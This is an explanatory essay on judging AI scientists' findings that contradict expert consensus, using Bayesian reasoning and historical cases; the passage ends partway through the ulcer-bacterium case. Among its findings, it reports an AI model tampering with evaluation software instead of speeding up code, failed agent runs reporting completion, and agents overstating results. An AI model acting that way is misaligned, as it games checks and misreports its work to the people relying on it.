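# How to judge surprising findings from AI scientists that contradict expert consensus

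## AI scientists and the findings they produce

An AI scientist is a computer system that does several stages of research by itself, such as proposing hypotheses, running analyses or experiments, and writing up the results. Early ones, built from the 2000s on, each worked in one narrow field. By 2026 anyone with access to a commercial language model can run one on almost any theoretical subject, and the systems produce findings faster than people can check them. Some of those findings contradict what experts believe, and editors, funders and scientists have to decide whether they are discoveries or confidently stated errors, often before anyone has repeated the work.

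For *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf agents (language models that use tools and run in a loop) a scope, a collection of papers and an instruction to keep going, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science, but Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked and do not vouch for the rest.

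### What counts as an AI scientist

Definitions of an AI scientist vary. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term for systems that combine hypothesis, experiment, interpretation and revision of belief in one loop. By that standard AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a valuable predictor but not a scientist. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, set a lower bar for what they call a research agent, which must be driven by a language model and choose its own next action in at least one stage of research. A definition that required such choices in several stages would fall between the two.

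King also grades autonomy from level 0, where a computer performs only the calculations a person requests, to level 5, where a system picks important problems and invents its own methods. The grades do not measure quality. King notes that important discoveries can come from a system at level 3, and that one at level 5 can turn out work that is trivial or wrong.

Programs of the 1960s to 1980s could infer molecular structures from chemical data or rediscover known physical laws from tables of numbers, but they ran no experiments. King's team later built Adam, a "robot scientist" that ran its own experiments on baker's yeast. According to the University of Cambridge (2009), Adam proposed which genes code for certain enzymes, devised tests, ran them with laboratory robots, interpreted the results and repeated the cycle. People then confirmed its conclusions by hand. Autonomous materials laboratories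 apply a similar cycle to chemistry, with an algorithm choosing each experiment based on the last one's results. The best known, A-Lab, reported dozens of new inorganic compounds in 2023, though critics later questioned how it had identified them.

Language models widened the range of research that AI scientists can do. The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, works in machine learning, where experiments run entirely on a computer. It generates ideas, writes and runs code, drafts a paper and reviews the draft. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One scored above the acceptance threshold, but the team judged that none would have met the standard of the main conference. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Co-Scientist as a set of agents that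 generate, debate and refine hypotheses, which researchers then test. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system of the same name that takes a dataset and an open-ended objective, works for up to 12 hours and writes reports on what it found.

The notable results from the large agent teams of 2026 have been mostly in mathematics. In August, Anthropic reported that its model Claude, coordinating about sixty subagents, had sharply improved a long-standing partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. A staff member with no mathematical training had started the run. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, followed in September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents reached it in about 88 hours.

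### Four kinds of finding

How to check a finding depends less on which system produced it than on what sort of finding it is.

A proof contains the evidence for its conclusion. OpenAI's agents proved that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. A competent reader can check the steps, and so can a computer, because the agents also produced a version in Lean, a formal language in which a small program verifies every inference. Explicit constructions can also be checked directly. Someone who announces a faster method of multiplying matrices has to provide the method, and anyone can then try it and count the operations.

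Readers must take more on trust when a finding comes from an analysis of existing data. Mitchener and colleagues gave Kosmos chemical measurements from the brains of mice, some of which had cooled into a torpor-like state. Kosmos reported that the cooled brains had less of the raw materials for nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, but more finished nucleotides. A second analyst can rerun the code on the same measurements and check whether the results match. But rerunning the code doesn't show whether the measurements were sound or whether Kosmos picked a sensible test. King warns that a statistical analysis may be mathematically correct and still answer the wrong question.

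Checking a laboratory result requires new experiments. Adam's conclusion that a particular yeast gene codes for a particular enzyme depends on how real yeast grows, so testing it means growing yeast. That takes equipment, skill and time, and the equipment can introduce errors. For example, a robot can issue the right command and still fail to carry it out.

Other findings are interpretations, which join several results into an explanation. Kosmos concluded from the mouse data, for example, that a cooled brain recycles nucleotides instead of making new ones. That conclusion could be wrong even if every measurement behind it is right, because the dataset recorded how much of each substance was present, not how fast the brain was producing it. Mitchener and colleagues concede that the data cannot definitively rule out new production. A single rerun cannot settle such a claim. Someone has to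 think of a rival explanation and then find an observation that would distinguish the two.

Ding and colleagues rank the available checks in much the same order, with formal verifiers at the top, executable tests and physical experiments below them, and a model's own opinion at the bottom. One paper can contain all four kinds of finding, as the mouse study nearly does. It therefore helps to identify which kind the surprising claim is, since a paper with flawless code may be surprising only in its interpretation.

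### What it means to contradict consensus

A consensus-contradicting finding is one that, if true, means something most experts in the field accept is wrong. Many new findings don't contradict consensus. For example, when Adam linked genes to "orphan" enzymes, whose genes nobody had identified, it filled a gap in knowledge without contradicting what experts believed.

How to judge a finding that really contradicts the consensus depends largely on what it contradicts. If it contradicts a measured value, the number of independent measurements behind that value matters more than the number of textbooks that repeat it. Many laboratories have measured the mass of the proton by different methods and stated their margins of error, so a result far outside those margins implies that either the new result is wrong or all the earlier ones were wrong in the same direction. Other accepted values rest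 on one old measurement that everybody copies, and those are much easier to overturn.

A well-tested theory has broader support. A machine that put out more energy than it took in would contradict the conservation of energy, which is supported by the recorded behavior of engines, chemical reactions and planets. Its inventor would have to explain why all of these had seemed to conserve energy.

Experts also hold beliefs that nobody has proved. Until November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was one of them. It states that certain points of a function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on a single line. Computers had checked trillions of these points without finding an exception, and most mathematicians believed the hypothesis. A counterexample would have contradicted a belief backed by a good deal of evidence, but this kind of evidence can mislead because trillions of cases are still a vanishing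 share of infinitely many.

On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and found the steps valid. A week earlier forecasters had still put the date at 2035, according to a comment that the blogger Zvi (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof contradicted only that forecast and confirmed what mathematicians believed. Expectations about what somebody will manage to do, and by when, are poor grounds for doubting a result that already exists.

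When people say a finding is impossible, they may mean that it violates conservation of energy or that several good groups tried and gave up, and they don't always say which. Asking what else would have to be false if the finding were true usually shows which they mean.

### Confidence without accountability

A human author's tone is some evidence of whether a claim is true, because careful researchers hedge when they are unsure and colleagues remember those who don't. A language model writes equally fluent prose for true and false claims. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a 2026 benchmark of 97 scientific workflows on which, in one widely used setup, three quarters of the failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete. Even if every successful run ended with that message too, it would be only a third more common after success than after failure, which makes it very weak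 evidence that a run succeeded. The models in that test are older than the best current ones, and newer models fail less often, but Lu and colleagues still list being "overconfidently wrong" among the weaknesses that have proved surprisingly hard to remove.

Mo (2026) argues in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that people believe human scientists' explanations because of social checks, since nobody can inspect a human brain either. A researcher whose explanations prove unreliable loses credibility, institutions can exclude one who commits misconduct, and colleagues can ask follow-up questions. An AI agent has no reputation to protect, and nobody can meaningfully punish it. It will answer questions, but its answers may not describe how it reached its result.

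Mo proposes that systems automatically save a work record: the code, logs, data and discarded attempts behind a finding. The robot scientist Adam had a similar record. *The Automation of Science*, the 2009 paper that introduced Adam, set out its research in a formal structure of more than 10,000 units. Later systems disclose less. Of the 24 that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

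But human scientists rationalize too. They make their account of a discovery neater afterwards, and sometimes they can't explain how they made it. The chemist August Kekulé claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream. The origin of a claim does not determine whether it is true. In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery (how somebody came by an idea) from the context of justification (what supports it).

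The restraints on human scientists are also weaker than Mo's argument requires. Gusev and Bernal Neira collect figures showing that journals retract at most a few papers in every thousand, while large replication projects failed to reproduce more than a third of the results they tested in experimental economics and nearly two thirds in psychology. Most researchers who publish a wrong result evidently face no formal penalty for it. Questioning a machine can also sometimes be useful. Mo recounts a 2025 test in which OpenAI's model o3, told to speed up some code, tampered with the evaluation software instead. When asked afterwards whether the user had wanted this, it answered "no" all ten times.

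The reply is right about truth, but it does not restore the value of confidence as evidence. An author's lack of reputation is no reason to think a finding false, but it does remove one reason to think it true, so other checks have to provide that support. A machine-checked proof needs no extra support because readers never relied on its author, whereas they usually accept much of an interpretation on the author's judgment.

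Some accountability returns when a named person vouches for the result. Publishing relies on authors to check their work and answer for it before reviewers check it again. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that someone who can generate more than they can read has skipped the first check, and no amount of review replaces it. It is therefore worth finding out who has read all of the work and put their name to it. A company that vouches for results from a system it sells is risking its reputation, but it also has an interest in promoting the product.

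### Two ways to be wrong

A judge of such a finding can accept a false one or reject a true one.

Accepting a false finding wastes the work people build on it. Mo imagines a biology laboratory whose AI suggests 10,000 variants of a compound. If 1% of them look good only because of a quirk in the dataset, the laboratory spends months chasing 100 false leads. Cory-Wright argues in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* that small errors can compound into years of lost effort. In medicine, a false finding could also harm patients, although later stages of testing guard against this. Nature Asia (2026) notes that treatments proposed by Robin, another AI scientist, would still have to pass preclinical tests and clinical trials.

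The harm from rejecting a true finding is harder to see, because no failed experiment exposes the mistake. The field keeps relying on a false belief, and whatever the discovery would have made possible comes late or from somebody else. A large volume of AI output makes rejecting findings more tempting, since a reviewer with a hundred claims to read can save a great deal of time by dismissing them all, and can usually justify this afterwards by pointing to some bad ones.

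Reducing wrongful acceptances tends to increase wrongful rejections, and vice versa. Lu and colleagues compared human reviewers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with an automated reviewer they had built. The humans accepted 17% of the papers they should have rejected and rejected 52% of those they should have accepted. On papers from 2025, the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected and rejected 17% of those it should have accepted. Averaged over good and bad papers, both were right 66% of the time, so that score alone doesn't show that the humans were strict and the automated reviewer lenient. "Should have" here means only that other human reviewers made that decision, which is an imperfect guide to the truth.

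How strictly to judge a finding depends on how it will be used. If a laboratory will use it only to choose next week's experiment, a lot of doubt is acceptable, because the experiment will expose a mistake before it does much harm. A finding that would change how doctors treat patients needs a stricter standard. In either case, the judge can usually leave the question open and ask for one more check.

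## How much evidence a surprising finding needs

How many checks a finding needs depends on how likely it was to begin with and on how well each check separates true claims from false ones. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, combines the two. It is simplest when written in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

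The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before counting the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after counting it. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which true claims pass a check divided by the rate at which false claims pass it. If both pass equally often, the ratio is 1 and passing the check doesn't change the odds.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI scientist produces 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, so the prior odds that any one of them is true are 1 to 99. True hypotheses pass a check 80% of the time and false ones 5% of the time, which makes the likelihood ratio 16. About 8 true hypotheses and 50 false ones pass. The posterior odds are 16 to 99, so a hypothesis that passes has about a 14% chance of being true. If the system announced everything that passed, its false discovery rate (the share of announced findings that are false) would be about 86%.

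This figure is much worse than people often expect from a check that catches 95% of false hypotheses, because there are 99 false hypotheses for every true one. The 5% that the check misses therefore amounts to about five false hypotheses for every true one.

A second check with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 16 again, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| Independent checks passed | True hypotheses left | False hypotheses left | Share true |
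|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 1 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

A hypothesis that passes three tests is nearly certain to be true, but requiring all three passes would reject about half of all true hypotheses.

The order of the checks changes their total cost but not the final odds. Suppose one check costs $10 per hypothesis and another, a laboratory experiment, costs $1,000. Running the cheap check on all 1,000 hypotheses and then the experiment on the 58 or so that pass costs about $68,000. Running the experiment first costs about $1 million and leaves the same hypotheses. Cheap checks should therefore come first, unless they reject too many true claims.

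The most effective way to strengthen a check is usually to make it harder for false claims to pass. Raising the share of true hypotheses that pass from 80% to 100% would increase the likelihood ratio only from 16 to 20, while cutting the share of false hypotheses that pass from 5% to 0.5% would increase it to 160. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) illustrates this with systems that reconstruct what a person is seeing from brain activity. Image generators make realistic pictures whether or not the brain data contribute anything. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic and 90% of spurious ones do too. Realism then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. A harder test for the same pictures is whether each reconstruction can be used to pick out the image the person saw from 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and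 spurious ones 1%, the ratio is 90.

### Searching more hypotheses

An AI scientist can test 10,000 hypotheses instead of 1,000. If the same share of them are true, 80 true and 495 false ones pass the check. The false discovery rate is still 86%, but there are ten times as many false findings. The rate will probably rise too, because researchers tend to try their most promising ideas first. If the additional 9,000 hypotheses contain only 10 true ones, 3% of all the hypotheses that pass, out of the 10,000 tested, are true. Keeping the number of false findings at about 50 would require a check that passes only 0.5% of false hypotheses.

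Trying many analyses of a single hypothesis is harder to spot. Suppose an agent analyzes a false hypothesis in 20 different ways, each with a 5% chance of a positive result, and reports the best. If the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one positive is 64%. A true hypothesis is almost certain to produce one as well, so the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to about 1.6, and a hypothesis that had a 1% chance of being true before the result has less than a 2% chance after it. Kamitani and Shirakawa show that, in general, as the ratio approaches 1, the share of published findings that are true falls to the share of true hypotheses in the original pool. Analyses of the same data overlap, so 20 of them raise the chance of a false positive less than 20 independent ones would, but a reader who sees only the best result can't tell how many other analyses failed. One remedy is to run the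 whole procedure, including the choice of the best result, on data simulated from a null model, in which only chance is at work.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, showed how much defensible choices of analysis can change a result. They gave two agents the same American health survey and asked one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no such link. Both agents had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, and both succeeded. The first reported a small association with a p-value of 0.0006, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an association that strong. The second reported an effect of almost exactly zero, with a p-value of 0.855.

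The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's margin of error included the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was therefore too imprecise to rule out the association. But either report, read alone, would have looked like a straightforward answer.

Agents also do this without being told which answer to find. A computational biologist who used the system in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) to explore genetic data found that it often went straight to running many statistical tests, then emphasized the results that passed strict filters instead of presenting the work as exploratory. How much a strict filter helps depends on how many tests were run.

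### When checks share their errors

In the worked example, a second check raised the probability that the hypothesis was true from 14% to 72% because its mistakes were independent of the first check's. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, every false hypothesis that passed the first also passes the second, and the probability stays at 14%. For an intermediate case, suppose that half of the false hypotheses that passed the first check also pass the second, while true ones still pass 80% of the time. The second check then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 and raises the probability to about 21%. It would take about six checks with that ratio to equal one independent check.

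AI models' errors overlap heavily, so asking several models for their opinion adds fewer independent checks than the number of models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the 91% of the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98% of the questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models agreed more.

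None of these studies measured reviews of scientific findings, where the overlap could be larger or smaller. Still, their results make it unsafe to count approval from three models as three independent checks. A new experiment by a different group using different instruments shares far fewer sources of error with the original work.

Even a small chance of a shared fault limits what repeated checks can establish. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyzed this problem for archaeological measurements, legal evidence and tests of prime numbers. Suppose the worked example includes a 1% chance of a hidden fault that makes every check pass whether or not the claim is true. After two passes, a hypothesis is then true about 34% of the time, not 72%. A third pass leaves the figure at 34%, and a fourth lowers it to about 30%. True hypotheses sometimes fail a check,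 so a long unbroken run of passes increasingly suggests the fault. At that point, looking for what the existing checks have in common is more useful than running another check of the same kind.

### Setting the prior odds

The example began with a known share of true hypotheses. For a real finding that contradicts consensus, the judge has to estimate that share. A reasonable starting point is how often beliefs with similar support have turned out to be wrong. Textbooks may present both a conservation law and the result of a single psychology experiment as established, but psychology's poor replication record makes the experimental result far more likely to be wrong.

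A finding that supports a particular alternative to the consensus also needs more evidence than one that only shows the consensus is wrong. Suppose an accepted effect rests on one small study and has a 25% chance of being unreal. A finding that merely denies the effect then has a 25% chance of being right, and passing the check once raises that to 84%. If an accepted explanation has the same 25% chance of being wrong, but there are five equally plausible replacements, a finding that backs one of them starts at 5%, and passing the same check raises that to only 46%.

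Published papers can make a consensus look better supported than it is. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, searched the abstracts of 39 million papers for claims that there is no effect, relationship or difference. On average, 74% of papers in medicine and 77% in the social sciences contained none. If researchers leave their null results unpublished, the average published effect is too large, and a simulation by Bao and colleagues suggests that this distorts small effects most. So a finding that a small, widely accepted effect does not exist deserves better prior odds than the number of papers against it implies.

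Asking experts for the prior odds is sensible, but their answers need some correction. Bao and colleagues also had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that AI models had generated from the scientists' own papers. The scientists judged a hypothesis more likely to be true the more it resembled their own. That may partly reflect knowledge, since people who have studied a problem for years probably have good ideas about it. It could also reflect attachment to their own ideas, and the ratings can't separate the two because nobody tested the hypotheses.

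The judge often doesn't need an exact prior probability. A check with a likelihood ratio of 16 brings a claim to even odds if the prior odds were 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. The judge then only has to decide whether the claim's prior probability was above or below that. If every reasonable estimate falls on the same side, people can disagree about the prior odds and still reach the same verdict. If the estimates fall on both sides, the evidence is too weak to settle the matter, and another independent check will help more than further argument.

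### Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes' rule supports the maxim if "extraordinary claims" means improbable ones. A claim with prior odds of one to a million needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million just to become as likely as not, and no single standard check provides that.

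Ordinary checks can still provide enough evidence for an extraordinary claim. Five independent checks, each with a likelihood ratio of 16, give a combined ratio of slightly more than a million. Strong evidence can also take little work to get. A counterexample to a conjecture that most mathematicians believe would be an extraordinary claim, but a short calculation might confirm it, because a false counterexample would almost certainly fail a correct calculation.

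Very large ratios require very reliable checks. If there is a 1% chance of a fault that would make a false claim pass every check, the combined ratio can't exceed 100, however many checks there are. A claim that started with a one-in-a-million chance of being true would then still have less than a one-in-10,000 chance. This is why physicists doubted the 2011 measurement of neutrinos traveling faster than light. The statistics had practically excluded chance, but an undiscovered equipment fault was far more likely than a failure of relativity.

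The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence has two weaknesses in practice. "Extraordinary" can mean improbable, unfamiliar or unwelcome, but only improbability justifies a higher standard. The maxim also sets no limit on how much evidence is required, so a determined skeptic can ask for more after every success. Stating the prior odds and the required likelihood ratio before the results come in leaves much less room for this. A skeptic who put the odds at 1 to 99 and agreed that three independent checks would together meet the required ratio cannot consistently call the claim improbable after it passes all three.

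### Findings selected for being surprising

By this reasoning, whether a finding came from an AI matters only if it changes the prior odds or the likelihood ratio. How a system chooses its hypotheses affects how likely they are to be true, and some systems deliberately look for surprises.

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that receives a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, and agents write and run code to test it. The system measures surprise by repeatedly asking the model whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the result (30 times each with GPT-4o). If the model answers "true" 9 times before and 27 times after, the method's formula, which pools both sets of answers, raises the estimated belief from 31% to 60%. The result counts as a surprise because the estimate has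 crossed 50%.

The system uses these surprises to choose which hypotheses to test next, through a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The hypotheses form a tree, in which each new hypothesis builds on the experiments along its branch. To decide where to extend the tree, the system adds a branch's average rate of surprises to a bonus for branches it has seldom visited. It therefore spends most of its effort where surprises have been common but still samples other branches.

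Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioral science, allowing it up to 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than rival search methods and did best on 17 of the datasets. People with at least a master's degree in a scientific or technical subject then rated findings from four datasets. About two thirds of the findings that had surprised the model also surprised the raters. When the system instead searched for hypotheses that the model simply called surprising, interesting or useful, the figure was 11% to 21%.

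The measure therefore tracks human surprise fairly well, but the study did not establish that the findings were true, because the raters only gave their beliefs and did not test anything on new data. In a separate check of 175 hypotheses from one dataset, annotators judged that about 98% of the experiments were valid and that the code had carried them out faithfully. This is good evidence that the experiments tested the intended hypotheses, but it doesn't show that the same pattern would appear in another dataset. In most of the surprises, the model had predicted a relationship that the data did not support. A small or noisy dataset can fail to support a relationship even when it is real.

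Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect more errors among surprising results. If two hypotheses pass the check from the worked example, one that seemed 50% likely beforehand is now 94% likely, while one that seemed 1% likely is now 14% likely. A search for surprising results would select the second, which is much more likely to be wrong if the initial estimates were sound.

That is a sensible way to choose what to investigate next, since confirming what everyone expects teaches little. It becomes a problem when someone treats the output as a list of discoveries. Agarwal and colleagues themselves warn that the system may produce spurious findings without human oversight.

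### Agents that keep to the familiar answer

AutoDiscovery's designers built it to look for surprises. Other agents may make the opposite mistake and stick to a well-known answer when their own data support a different one.

In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) built simulated worlds with slightly altered physical laws. In one, gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. A Claude agent received tables of observations with neutral variable names and had to work out the law. Chauhan tested whether the agent's law predicted new data and, separately, whether it matched the law behind the simulation. Of 20 trials with a readable answer, 4 passed both tests, 6 passed only the prediction test, 3 passed only the matching test, and 7 passed neither.

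In one trial, drag grew with speed to the power 1.6. The agent's own fit gave a power of about 1.54, but the agent chose the familiar law, in which drag is proportional to speed, because it was simpler. Its answer still predicted the new data well enough to pass. When the law of gravity was altered instead, agents found the altered power in four of five trials. One agent used the slow rotation of the orbit to rule out the ordinary law.

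Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned trials, and only two of the completed ones used unaltered laws. That is too few to tell whether familiarity misled the agents or the problems were simply hard. Chauhan had also not finished checking whether the observations contained enough information to tell the laws apart.

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents questions about gene activity in single cells, then edited the data files to support a different answer. Claude agents, including one running Opus 5.5, answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. They followed the edited data in only 61% of runs. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology, but in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agents never mentioned a conflict. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with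 meaningless codes in ten questions about genes, the share of runs that followed the edited data rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyze the data, but their prior knowledge of the genes had interfered.

Agents also ignore evidence when it doesn't conflict with a famous answer. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested three models on tasks such as identifying the chemicals in an unknown solution. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the team labeled each step of 619 runs. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the runs, made untested claims in 53%, and revised a belief in response to contradictory evidence in only 26%. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because one of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the labeling. All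 three models are older than the best current ones.

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, looked for where agents' reasoning fails. Their agents experimented on simulated networks of 20 genes to find a hidden fault. When several faults could explain the symptoms but experiments could tell them apart, the agents ran at least one distinguishing experiment in 91% of sessions. They named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. Gogleva and colleagues then showed models the full record of an investigation and two possible faults. The models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time when the record also listed the result each fault would predict, but only 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out the predictions themselves.

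In terms of Bayes' rule, the models could use a likelihood ratio but had trouble calculating one. They also struggled to recognize a ratio of 1. When both faults predicted practically the same result, most models picked whichever prediction was numerically closer instead of concluding that the experiment was uninformative. It therefore helps to ask an agent what result it would have expected if its claim were false. If it has no answer, or would have expected the same result either way, the experiment doesn't support the claim.

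Agents sometimes change their minds when evidence contradicts what they've been told. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted a false statement about particle physics in the instructions to five agents, and all five rejected it after looking at their simulations. But one of them then defended its preferred measurement with claims that its own tables contradicted. Requiring agents to track their beliefs can also help. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents did not record and revise their beliefs unprompted, but they changed their minds in both directions under a protocol that required them to do so.

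Zhang and Li's experiment suggests that because agents prefer familiar answers, an agent's report against the consensus can be stronger evidence than its agreement, as long as nobody built or instructed the agent to look for surprises. Agents gave the unfamiliar answer in 61% of runs when the data supported it. When the data supported the familiar answer, they answered wrongly only about 5% of the time. An unfamiliar answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 12 in favor of the data supporting it. A familiar answer has a ratio of only about 3, because the agents also gave it in 30% of runs where the data contradicted it. These figures come from multiple-choice questions, and they concern what the data show, not whether the data are sound.

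## What earlier outsider claims show

Scientists had to judge surprising claims from unlikely sources long before AI scientists existed. In the six well-known cases below, three claims were right, two were wrong, and one was right about what had happened but wrong about the cause.

Some of the claimants were insiders. Dan Shechtman, who discovered quasicrystals, was an expert in electron microscopy, and the OPERA team, which reported neutrinos traveling faster than light, was made up of professional particle physicists. People doubted them because of what they claimed, whereas much of the doubt about Srinivasa Ramanujan concerned who he was.

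### Ramanujan's letter to Hardy

In January 1913 Ramanujan, a 25-year-old accounts clerk in Madras with no degree, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy about 120 theorems with almost no proofs. Most contradicted no established result, but a few looked wrong. Ramanujan claimed to have a nearly exact formula for counting prime numbers, which Hardy had described in a book as undiscovered. He also gave −1/12 as the sum of 1 + 2 + 3 + ⋯, a series that grows without limit.

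Other mathematicians had already passed up the chance to help Ramanujan. According to Wolfram's *Who Was Ramanujan?*, a London professor replied that Ramanujan had some ability but had "got on to wrong lines", and two others apparently never answered.

In his lectures, *Ramanujan* (reprinted 1999), Hardy recalled that he started by looking for anything he recognized in Ramanujan's letter. One formula was a classical result, and another had appeared in a 1907 paper. He proved two of the integrals himself, with more trouble than he had expected. Three other formulas defeated him completely. He decided that they must be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them, and that the writer must be honest, because great mathematicians are more common than frauds of such skill. Hardy was using Bayes' rule informally, by comparing how likely a genius and an impostor were to write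 such a letter.

MacTutor's *8th February* quotes Hardy's reply, sent about a week after the letter arrived. In it, Hardy asked for proofs and sorted the theorems into those already known, those new but mainly curious, and those that seemed new and important. Wolfram notes that Hardy immediately put only the claims about primes in the last group.

Those claims were wrong. In the obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921), Hardy explained that Ramanujan had in effect assumed that the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, had no complex zeros. The main terms of his formulas were correct, but the errors were much larger than he believed. But other mathematicians later proved the three formulas that had defeated Hardy. Even −1/12 makes sense as the value of the zeta function at −1, although it isn't a sum in the ordinary sense.

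Hardy recognized Ramanujan's ability within days, but he couldn't infer from it which theorems were true. Ramanujan's success with integrals and series was poor evidence for his work on primes, where his methods failed. When someone submits many claims, the ones found to be correct support the rest only if the same methods work for both.

### Quasicrystals

In April 1982, at the US National Bureau of Standards, Shechtman passed an electron beam through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminum and manganese. The beam produced a pattern of sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. Crystallographers believed that only solids whose atoms repeat at regular intervals could produce sharp spots, and geometry rules out tenfold symmetry in those solids. The obvious explanation was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together and appear to have a forbidden symmetry.

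*Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (Physics Today, 2011) describes how Shechtman tested this explanation the same day. If the crystals were twins, different spots would come from different parts of the sample, but he traced every spot to a single grain. A beam 20 nanometers wide, too narrow to cover several twins, also reproduced the whole pattern.

John Cahn, the senior scientist who had invited Shechtman to the bureau, nevertheless told him it was twinning. Cahn had not seen the data. *Tribute to the support groups in the quasicrystal discovery* (Hargittai, 2024) quotes an interview in which he said that seeing them in 1982 would have saved two years. Shechtman's first manuscript buried the discovery in half a paragraph of a long paper about alloys, and a journal rejected it as unsuited to its readers. Shechtman, Cahn and two colleagues then published a short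 paper about only the new material in November 1984.

Researchers quickly confirmed Shechtman's finding. Gratias and Quiquandon (2019) report in *Discovery of quasicrystals* that by January 1985 French researchers had reproduced the material and taken images that ruled out twinning. Gratias was one of Shechtman's coauthors, so this is a participant's account. The theorists Paul Steinhardt and Dov Levine had also been calculating the pattern that an orderly solid would produce if its structure never repeated, and their pattern closely matched Shechtman's.

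The chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, still maintained that the crystals were twins. Doubt was reasonable at first. According to Physics Today, the early samples were too small for X-ray measurements, and their flaws blurred the diffraction spots. The samples might have been an unusual glass or an ordinary crystal with a very large repeating unit. In 1987 a Japanese team made stable quasicrystals that could grow large and nearly perfect, and measurements of such crystals ruled out the rival explanations.

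NIST's *The Nobel Moment* describes two skeptical responses to quasicrystals. The International Union of Crystallography asked for X-ray data, received them, and changed its definition of a crystal in the early 1990s. Pauling proposed ever more complicated forms of twinning and died in 1994 without accepting quasicrystals.

### The ulcer bacterium

In the 1970s most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers and that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Pathologists had been describing curved bacteria there since about 1870, according to *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer*, but others had dismissed them as contaminants. A 1954 American study found none in 1,180 stomach samples, and *Helicobacter pylori Infection* links that result to a decline in interest.

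Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed the bacteria in 1979. He and Barry Marshall, a young physician, reported a link between the bacteria and stomach disease in 1983 and later argued that the bacteria caused ulcers.

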